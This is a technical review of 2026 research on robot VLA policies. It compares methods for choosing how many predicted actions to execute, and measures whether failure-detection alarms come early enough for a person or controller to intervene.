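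The rule depends on where entropy rises within the chunk, not on how high it is. Averages of 2.20, 2.22, 2.25, 2.60 and 2.65 also give three actions. A policy that is equally unsure about every step therefore gets no shorter horizon, although Liang and colleagues describe AAC as replanning sooner when entropy is high. The rule also favours early stops, because the same rise in a step's entropy changes the average less later in the chunk. In the example, the fourth step's own entropy is 1.65, which is 1.40 above the previous average and raises the average by 1.40/4 = 0.35. The same rise at the fourteenth step would add only 0.10.

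For translations and rotations, AAC uses the entropy of a Gaussian distribution fitted to the samples:

E = ½ log((2πe)^d · det Σ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the samples and d the number of components. Unlike FIPER's histogram entropy, this measure depends only on variance and covariance. On a single axis, samples split evenly between −1 and +1 have an entropy of 1.42, and samples spread evenly between −1 and +1 have 0.87. AAC can therefore rate a choice between two good plans as more uncertain than having no plan.

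The main tests used GR00T N1.5, which predicts 16 actions at a time and executes all of them by default. AAC raised its success rate from 59.7% to 62.0% on RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark of 24 kitchen tasks, and from 94.1% to 95.0% on LIBERO. But executing a fixed 8 actions per prediction raised it to 61.2% and 94.7%. AAC's leads of 0.8 and 0.3 percentage points over this fixed horizon could easily be chance, given 2,400 rollouts per method on RoboCasa and 2,000 on LIBERO.

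On a real arm, AAC succeeded in 49 of 60 attempts, compared with 40 for the default horizon. The default policy sometimes hit the table, while AAC stopped the gripper at a suitable height. The test did not include a shorter fixed horizon, so part of the gain may come from replanning more often, which doesn't require entropy.

### Signals from a single chunk

Three other methods avoid the 20 samples. Wang and colleagues' AutoHorizon uses the attention weights inside a VLA, which determine how much each predicted action draws on image patches, words and the other actions in the chunk. They found that all actions in a chunk draw on the same image regions with nearly equal weights, however far ahead the actions are. The actions also draw heavily on the first and last actions of the chunk, and this weight drops sharply a few positions away. Wang and colleagues interpret the drop as the limit of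 what the policy can predict.

To find this limit, AutoHorizon computes the average position μ that each action attends to and discards the 10% of actions whose attention is most spread out. It stops at the first remaining action where μ advances by less than 0.3. For example, if μ is 2.0, 3.1, 4.0 and 4.1 for successive actions, it advances by only 0.1 at the fourth, and the robot executes five actions (4.1 rounded down, plus one). The method repeats this from the end of the chunk, and if the stretches found from the two ends together cover the whole chunk, the robot executes all of it.

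With 50-action chunks on LIBERO, AutoHorizon averaged 95.3% success over the four suites. Choosing the best fixed horizon for each suite gave 95.0%, and drawing a random horizon at every call gave 85.4%. Most of the benefit thus comes from avoiding bad horizons. A search over fixed values also avoids them, but it takes many test rollouts.

Wang and colleagues also tried stopping when the variance of four sampled chunks exceeded a threshold. On the longest LIBERO tasks, this reached at most 79.2%, compared with 92.1% for AutoHorizon. The comparison is weak evidence about variance as a signal, because the robot executed the average of the four chunks, and that average can point at the obstacle when the samples disagree.

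*Knowing When to Stop* (Xu, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses each action's attention to the image and instruction to decide how much of a chunk to execute. Early actions in a chunk attend mostly to a few inputs, while later ones attend almost evenly to all of them. The entropy of these attention weights can't exceed ln N for N inputs, which is 6.9 for the 968 inputs of π0.5. The robot stops executing the chunk once the smoothed entropy stays above 95% of this maximum and hardly changes for several steps. If that never happens, it executes the whole chunk.

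Unlike Wang and colleagues, they compared their signal directly with action error on held-out demonstrations. The correlation was weak (0.19), and it was still only 0.21 after they controlled for later actions being harder to predict. The link was strongest at high entropy, where the top quarter of predictions had an average error 10.4 times that of the rest. This supports using entropy to cut off the worst predictions, but not as a fine measure of risk.

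The third method, DUAC, measures how a flow policy's velocity changes around the chunk it is generating. Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, compute for each future action

U = ((1 − s)² / s) · [d + (1 − s) · div v]

Here s is the position between noise (s = 0) and finished action (s = 1), d is the number of action components, and div v is the divergence, the sum of the rates at which each velocity component changes with its own action component. Suppose d = 1 and +1 is the only correct action. From a half-finished value x, the velocity must cover the remaining distance in the remaining time, so v = (1 − x)/(1 − s). Its slope in x is −1/(1 − s), so the bracket becomes 1 − 1 and the uncertainty U is zero. If the velocity didn't depend on x, U would be 0.011 at s = 0.9, the position that Ben-Ami and colleagues use.

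At s = 0.9, a chunk that will pass the obstacle on the right is near +0.9, far from any path to the left, so its score is close to zero even if another sample would have gone left. DUAC then applies AAC's stopping rule to these scores. In a task with two moka pots, where the robot can pick up either pot first, DUAC and AAC both succeeded in 75% of rollouts, but DUAC called the policy 14.7% less often. Like the STAC and ACE scores, DUAC's score stays low when the policy is confidently heading for the wrong side.

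### Agreement among predicted futures

*Commit While Futures Agree* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the predicted consequences of actions, because different movements may put a cup in the same place and a small change in movement may decide whether the gripper catches its rim. Its method, CA³C, samples three action chunks and uses a learned world model to predict compressed versions of the next camera images for each. The three predictions share the same random noise, so differences between them should come from the actions.

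For each future step, CA³C computes

U = D / M

where D is the average squared distance of the three futures from their mean and M is their average squared distance from the current image. In a simplified case with one number per image and a current value of 0, futures of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 give U = 0.007, because nearly all the predicted change is common to the three. Futures of −1, 1 and 1 give 0.89.

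CA³C fits a straight line to these scores over time and compares it with a line that bends upwards at some step. If the bend improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters, the robot stops executing the chunk at that step. Otherwise it executes the longest stretch allowed. The robot follows the chunk whose future lies closest to the mean of the three, so it always executes a real sample rather than an average. However, passing an obstacle on the left produces different images for a while than passing it on the right, so a harmless choice of side can still shorten the stretch the robot executes.

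On 24 LIBERO-Plus tasks, CA³C raised π0.5's success rate from 88.1% to 93.5%. The original policy executed 5 actions per call. Executing a fixed 8 or 10 actions per call raised success to 92.9%, so a longer fixed horizon recovers most of the gain. The largest figure in the abstract, a 71.8% cut in the failure rate, comes from one suite where CA³C raised success from 88.3% to 96.7%. On that suite, a fixed horizon of 8 also reached 96.7%, and a horizon of 10 reached 100%.

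Li and colleagues tested the two parts of the method separately. Choosing among the three samples without changing the horizon lowered success to 86.3%. Changing the horizon without choosing among samples gave 91.3%, less than the best fixed horizons achieved. On a real robot, the full method succeeded in 72 of 100 attempts and the original policy in 67, a difference that chance could explain.

### Do the gains survive re-testing?

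Several teams re-tested AAC and AutoHorizon as baselines for their own methods. Each comparison used the same trained policy for every method. The table lists success rates in percent, and the fixed-horizon column shows the result for the best single horizon each team tried. The LIBERO-PRO test included only one fixed horizon, 10.

| Tested by | Tasks | Fixed horizon | AAC | AutoHorizon | Tester's own method |
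|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 50 RoboTwin tasks, π0.5 | 57.8 | 59.1 | 59.0 | 64.2 |
| Nie and colleagues | LIBERO, GR00T N1.7 | 94.5 | – | 94.9 | 95.3 |
| Xu and colleagues | 10 RoboTwin tasks, π0.5 | 61.6 | 57.0 | 57.6 | 62.9 |
| Ben-Ami and colleagues | LIBERO-PRO, π0.5 | 47.2 | 48.7 | 47.3 | 49.2 |
| Ben-Ami and colleagues | RoboCasa, π0.5 | 51.8 | 47.1 | 49.2 | 52.3 |

AAC beat the fixed horizon in two of four comparisons, never by more than 1.5 percentage points, and lost by more than 4 points in the other two. AutoHorizon beat the fixed horizon in three of five, by at most 1.2 points. Results for AAC also conflict on a task where one arm hands a block to the other. In Nie and colleagues' tests, AAC succeeded in 43.2% of rollouts, 10 percentage points more than a horizon of 25. In Xu and colleagues' tests, with separately trained policies, it succeeded in 10.0%, 15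 points less than a horizon of 25.

Each team had an incentive for its own method to do well, and the baselines may not have had the best settings. For example, Nie and colleagues adapted AAC to two-armed robots with joint-angle commands but kept the original minimum movement of 3.0. Even so, the teams' own methods beat the fixed horizon by only 0.5 to 2.0 points in four of the five rows. Xu and colleagues' method does save some computation. Its average horizon was 18 actions, while fixed horizons of 15 and 20 reached only 58.0% and 53.8%.

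The exception is PACE, by Nie and colleagues, which leads by 6.4 points on the RoboTwin tasks (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 8.9). PACE does not measure uncertainty. It computes each arm's planned speed from one chunk, smooths it, and ends execution at the first clear slowdown, because robots tend to slow down before a grasp or a release. The contrast of a slowdown is the smaller of the rise in speed before it and the fall that follows. If the speed starts at 0.1, rises to 0.8 and falls to 0.2, the contrast is 0.6. The threshold for this contrast comes from the demonstrations.

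Nie and colleagues also tested every fixed horizon from 1 to 50 on six representative tasks. The averages show how much of PACE's gain depends on when it replans.

| Rule for the execution horizon | Average success, six tasks |
|---|---|
| AutoHorizon | 72.5% |
| 25 actions at every call | 73.7% |
| AAC | 74.5% |
| Fixed at PACE's average horizon for each task | 75.1% |
| PACE | 79.8% |
| Best fixed horizon for each task | 80.3% |

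PACE does nearly as well as the best fixed horizon for each task. That horizon's score is somewhat inflated because it is the best of 50 noisy results, and an engineer couldn't know the best horizon in advance. PACE also beats a fixed horizon of the same average length by 4.7 points, so replanning at the right moments helps. There is no evidence yet that uncertainty identifies those moments better than the arm's speed does.

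### What each call costs

The computing time of these methods differs widely, and so do the measurements for the same method.

| Method | Measured by | Time per call without it (ms) | Time per call with it (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | Liang and colleagues | 83 | 106 |
| AAC | Xu and colleagues | 266 | 296 |
| AAC | Ben-Ami and colleagues | 68 | 583 |
| AutoHorizon | Xu and colleagues | 266 | 273 |
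| Attention to image and instruction | Xu and colleagues | 266 | 273 |
| DUAC | Ben-Ami and colleagues | 68 | 204 |
| PACE | Nie and colleagues | about 129 | about 129 |

The implementation may explain much of the spread in delay for AAC. Nie and colleagues, for instance, encode the images and the instruction once per call and reuse the result for all 20 chunks, so only the action generator repeats its computation. Liang and colleagues measured almost no added delay for up to 10 samples and 74 milliseconds for 40.

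A method that replans more often repeats this computation more often. On LIBERO-PRO, Ben-Ami and colleagues counted an average of 22 policy calls per episode for the fixed horizon, 28 for DUAC and 31 for AAC. Multiplying by each method's time per call gives about 1.5, 5.7 and 17.8 seconds of computation per episode. Such delays need not lower success rates in simulation, since the simulation can be paused while the network runs, but a real robot has to stop or keep following its old plan until the new one is ready.

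Xu and colleagues saw such pauses on a real two-armed robot. It succeeded in 11 of 60 attempts with AAC, 31 with a fixed horizon of 30, 33 with AutoHorizon and 37 with their own method. They blame AAC's short horizons, which broke up the movement. AAC's rule also favors early stops, which may have contributed.

Adaptive horizons can also reduce the number of policy calls. On a real arm that places objects on a plate, Nie and colleagues measured success rates of 87% with a fixed horizon of 5 and 88% with PACE, which made 84.6% fewer policy calls per successful episode. The success rate was 72% when the arm executed all 50 actions.

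Calling the policy sooner helps only if the new observation leads to a better plan. In another test of PACE, one gripper had to open a pencil case before the other arm put a pen in, but the case stayed half open. PACE shortened the horizon to 7 and then 6 actions near the case, so the policy received several new images of the half-open case. Each new chunk still continued with the insertion, and the attempt failed.

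## 2026: whether the warnings come in time to act

An alarm helps only while a person or a controller can still save the attempt. Most tests so far have timed alarms against the length of the rollout or the task's time limit, and both can extend long past the point where success became impossible.

Several 2026 studies measured how much time was available to act. Most used simulators because a simulator can restore any moment of a failed attempt and let the robot try again from there.

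### Restarting failed attempts

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown ran OpenVLA from 50 starting positions on each of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks. Of the 500 rollouts, 51.6% succeeded and the rest reached the 520-step limit. They kept 95 rollouts for testing, 51 of which were failures.

Their failure probe uses activations from OpenVLA's first layer, averaged over the part of the input that represents the camera image. A sparse autoencoder, which MIND also uses, turns these activations into 2,048 features. The probe averages each feature over the last 40 steps, then estimates the probability of failure using a separate logistic model for each time step. It raises an alarm when this estimate reaches a threshold twice in a row.

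To locate the point of no return in the 51 test failures, the team did the following:

1. They chose moments within 40 steps of the alarm and of any sudden rise in the failure estimate, about 16 per rollout.
2. At each moment, they restored the simulator and let the policy continue four times until the original time limit. OpenVLA normally takes its most probable action, which would only repeat the recorded failure, so the continuations drew actions at random from the policy's probabilities.
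3. They took the share of successful continuations as the chance of recovery.
4. They set the point of no return at the earliest moment after which this share never exceeded 10%. With four continuations, that means none succeeded.

The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 over all test frames. The AUROC was 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.79) when only frames before the point of no return were counted and compared with successful rollouts at the same time steps. The table's balanced accuracy is calculated from the other columns and treats a late alarm as a miss.

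| Alarm threshold | Successes flagged | Failures flagged in time | Median lead time (steps) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 | 0.60 |

The thresholds that give the longest warnings also raise the most false alarms. The strictest threshold catches a third of failures in time, with a median of 3.5 seconds to react at 20 steps a second. If the policy succeeds 90% of the time, only about one in five alarms at that threshold would be a timely warning of a real failure.

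Much of the probe's early accuracy may also come from identifying the task. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts to put a book in a caddy and in 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove. The published success rates imply that a predictor using only the task's identity would have an AUROC of about 0.70 on the 500 rollouts. The probe's AUROC was 0.68 during the first 80 steps and 0.71 before the point of no return. These figures pool all ten tasks, so they don't show whether the probe can distinguish a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Most of the sudden rises in the probe's failure estimate (83%) came after the chance of recovery had fallen to 10% or less.

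### How precisely four continuations locate the point

Four continuations give only a rough estimate of the policy's chance of success. If that chance is still 25% from some state, all four fail with probability 0.75⁴, or 32%. This error is less likely if the continuations from every later moment must also fail, since all eight continuations from two such states in a row would fail only 10% of the time.

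The same requirement can also place the point of no return too late. Suppose a stuck robot has a 2% chance of freeing itself in each continuation, and the team tests ten more moments, with 40 continuations in all. The chance that at least one succeeds is 55%, and a single success moves the point later, so alarms appear to come earlier relative to it than they did.

Drawing actions at random also changes the policy. In one rollout, the robot was stuck against the roof of a microwave from about step 207, but some random continuations freed it. When the robot was carrying an object, it dropped the object more often in random continuations than it does under the normal policy.

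The time limit also matters, since continuations with fewer than 100 steps left succeeded 0.2% of the time, compared with 18–23% for those with 200 left. For the AUROC of 0.71, the team therefore excluded failures whose point of no return came after step 420, as well as those that already looked unrecoverable at the first tested moment, leaving only 25 failures.

### The time available depends on the response

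Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *RESCUE*, with 128,340 continuations. They restored the simulator at every policy call and ran 4 continuations, or 16 where the result was close. They looked for the last state from which the robot still had an even chance of success by a cautious estimate.

On LIBERO-Plus, only 14 of 66 failures by OpenVLA-OFT contained such a state when the policy continued. In those 14, the last such state came at a median of step 44 of 220. In the other 52 failures, no state qualified, so even a perfect alarm could not have helped the policy finish on its own.

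The team then tried a fixed recovery script, in which the robot pauses, puts down anything it is holding, moves its gripper away and returns control to the policy. With this script, 33 of the 66 failures contained a state with an even chance, and the median position of the last such state moved to step 64. The script left the count unchanged for π0.5, at 25 of 55 failures, and lowered it for two deliberately weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT.

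When the policy simply continued, every monitor tested was late in more than half of the failures it could be compared on. A late alarm is one raised after the last state from which success was still possible. However, a random alarm was also late in about 73% of recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures, so alarms come late partly because the chance of success disappears early.

### Counting back from a recorded failure

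In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested whether OpenVLA's activations change shortly before a failure. They covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which lowered the policy's success rate on five LIBERO-10 tasks from 57% to 17%. They then trained a logistic probe to recognize the last steps before each recorded failure time.

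Within failed rollouts, the probe separated the last 15 steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. This is far above the 0.71 that Rogers, Lin and Brown measured, but the test is much easier. The recorded failure time is when the robot first grips the wrong object, drops one or stalls. A stall is recorded only after the robot has made almost no progress for 25 steps, so the last 15 steps before that time are already part of the stall. If none of these events occurs, the failure time is the time limit, and a warning 15 steps before that is too late for almost any recovery. The window could contain a real early warning only for drops and wrong objects, and the reported AUROC combines these with the other cases.

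Mahato and Ren did not check the failure times by hand. The probe's training and test rollouts shared tasks, starting positions and random seed. The AUROC fell to 0.689 when the camera image was shifted instead of partly covered.

The probe also raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per rollout with a normal image. In a test with the black rectangle, where the robot did nothing while a warning was active, the probe's lead time was 182 steps, or 12 times the length of the window. But the probe raised about ten warnings per rollout, so some would come early by chance.

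### Delay after a visible mistake

Podolinsky and colleagues had a vision-language model mark the failure times for VLA-TuG. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) had three people mark the times for half of their failures, and measured how long after the marked time the alarm came. They used a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. In simulation, it picked up a needle and placed a ring over a post. On the real system, it pulled back synthetic tissue and inserted a shunt.

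Their detector uses a flow model trained on successful demonstrations. Given four compressed past camera images and the next four commanded actions, the model generates the compressed image that should follow. At run time, the detector runs the flow backward from the real image to noise and, like logpZO, scores how far that noise is from typical values. The alarm threshold is the highest score from 19 successful rollouts, the fewest that can support a 5% bound on false alarms.

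With the camera on the robot's wrist, the detector caught 95.6% of 320 failures and flagged 2 of 80 successes. With a fixed camera, it caught 46.2% of the failures. The team caused 230 of the failures deliberately, for example by forcing the gripper open. The wrist-camera detector caught 98.7% of these and 87.8% of the policy's own failures.

The wrist-camera alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began on average, but the delay varied widely by type of failure.

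| Failure | Average delay (s) |
|---|---|
| Tissue slips out of the gripper (real) | 0.07 |
| Ring drops (simulated) | 0.32 |
| Needle drops (simulated) | 0.44 |
| Shunt misses its opening (real) | 1.58 |
| Ring misses the post (simulated) | 2.33 |
| Needle starts in an unfamiliar position (simulated) | 3.44 |

The alarm goes off quickly after sudden changes but takes seconds to respond to gradual ones. The simulation ran at about a fifth of real speed, so its delays don't carry over directly to a real robot. On 192 failures that both methods caught, this alarm came 0.54 seconds sooner than logpZO's.

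### Where the time goes

Between the first sign of trouble and a useful response, several delays can add up.

| Cause of delay | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next policy call | 8 steps per call at 10 steps a second | up to 0.8 s |
| Gathering evidence and scoring it | Huang and colleagues' surgical detector | 0.98 s on average |
| Scoring alone | logpZO on the nut task | 0.04 s |
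| Scoring with a large model | GPT-4o watching a video in 2024 | 14.0 s |
| Ignoring brief spikes | value function for opening doors | 2 s |
| Computing a new plan | π0.5, as measured by three teams | 0.07 to 0.27 s |

A longer window can make a detector more accurate but slower. In the surgical tests, the average delay on failures that every version caught rose from 0.63 seconds with one past image to 0.84 seconds with eight.

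The robot also keeps moving while the policy computes a new plan. At 20 steps a second, it executes about six more actions of the old plan during a delay of 0.27 seconds. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this delay. The system predicts what the camera should see if the planned actions work. If the real images differ too much from the prediction, it rewrites only the actions that the robot will not have executed by the time the new plan is ready.

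With a 5% target for false alarms, CheckVLA caught 77.9% of failures in time, compared with 48.6% for a version whose predictions ignored the planned actions. On simulated kitchen tasks, replanning after an alarm had a success rate of 31.5%, compared with 27.6% for replanning about equally often at regular intervals. Further changes, including a memory of earlier images, raised the success rate to 36.1%.

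Stopping the arm takes time as well. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) measured the last moment at which an emergency stop can prevent a drop when a robot carries an object on a flat tray at full speed. They replayed each drop with the stop applied halfway to the fall, then tried an earlier stop if the object still fell or a later one if it didn't, until they found the last time step that worked.

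This search assumes that if stopping at one moment works, stopping at any earlier moment works too. This may not hold for other responses, such as running a recovery script. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues re-tested 20 failures with more continuations, the script's chance of success rose and fell during 8 of them.

Shangguan and colleagues count an alarm after the last useful moment as an error. On 254 real movements, about 94% of their detector's alarms were correct and in time. Their timing score is higher for later alarms, because stopping too early wastes time, and the alarms came on average 93% of the way to the last useful moment. If that moment is half a second after the start, 35 milliseconds remain, which is about the time between two camera images and could be used up by a slower computer.

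None of these studies measured how long a person needs to take over, so that is the least certain part of the time budget. A 3.5-second warning may be enough for someone already watching the robot, but perhaps not for a supervisor with several robots and another task. If the robot can stop safely, only the detector and the arm have to be fast, and the person can take as long as needed.

### Stalls and missed grasps

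Stalls leave the most time to act, because the scene usually doesn't get worse while a robot is stuck. One feature found by Rogers, Lin and Brown rises sharply when the gripper stops beside a moka pot without lifting it. Of the 30 rollouts in which this feature was strongest, 29 failed.

A detector can recognize a stall only after some time without progress. The simplest monitor in the *RESCUE* tests counts policy calls since the gripper last moved more than a centimetre. It caught 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures on LIBERO-Plus, at step 133 on average, but the last state from which the recovery script had an even chance of success came at a median of step 64.

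A missed grasp leaves little time to act if the policy continues. The last state from which it still had an even chance of success came a median of 7 steps after the first grasp attempt, or about a third of a second at 20 steps a second. With the recovery script, this state came a median of 40 steps (2 seconds) later in the failures that could be compared. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), the robot retraced 50 to 150 steps after a predicted failure before the unchanged policy tried again, which lowered failure rates by 19–48% on long LIBERO tasks.

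If a failure does no damage, an alarm saves only the time the robot would have wasted. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared stopping and resetting after each alarm with letting every rollout run to its end. They assigned a penalty of 1 to each reset and 0.1 to a typical successful rollout. The simple stall monitor saved 87 steps per caught failure, worth 0.09 resets, but each false alarm added a penalty of about 1.24, including the new attempt. One false alarm cancelled the savings from about 14 caught failures. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 13.7% of rollouts, so the monitor could flag at most 1.0% of successes and still break even, but it flagged 7.3%. Even a detector that recognized every failure at the first step would break even only if it flagged no more than about 3% of successes.

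### Drops and collisions

Drops leave much less time. In the *RESCUE* tests, the last state with an even chance of success came a median of 34 steps before the object fell, or 1.7 seconds at 20 steps a second, so success was already unlikely while the robot still held the object. The surgical detector raised its alarms for a dropped needle or ring a fraction of a second after the drop, which is soon enough to pick the object up again if it is undamaged and within reach.

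On the fast-moving tray, slowing down worked better than stopping late. In one movement planned to take 1.2 seconds, the object fell after 0.86 seconds. When the robot slowed down as the predicted risk rose, it finished in 1.3 seconds without dropping it. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

An alarm is also more valuable if it prevents damage. The reset comparison leaves out damage because every failure in it was a robot running out of time. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and every alarm on a real failure came early enough to prevent that damage, then by the same formula the stall monitor could flag about 11% of successes, instead of 1.0%, and still be worth using. Its actual rate of 7.3% would fall within that limit.

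Collisions may leave the least time to act, but none of these studies reports them separately. The evidence that a learned warning can prevent a collision is mostly anecdotal, as in the case of the door-opening robot that stopped just before its elbow hit the frame.
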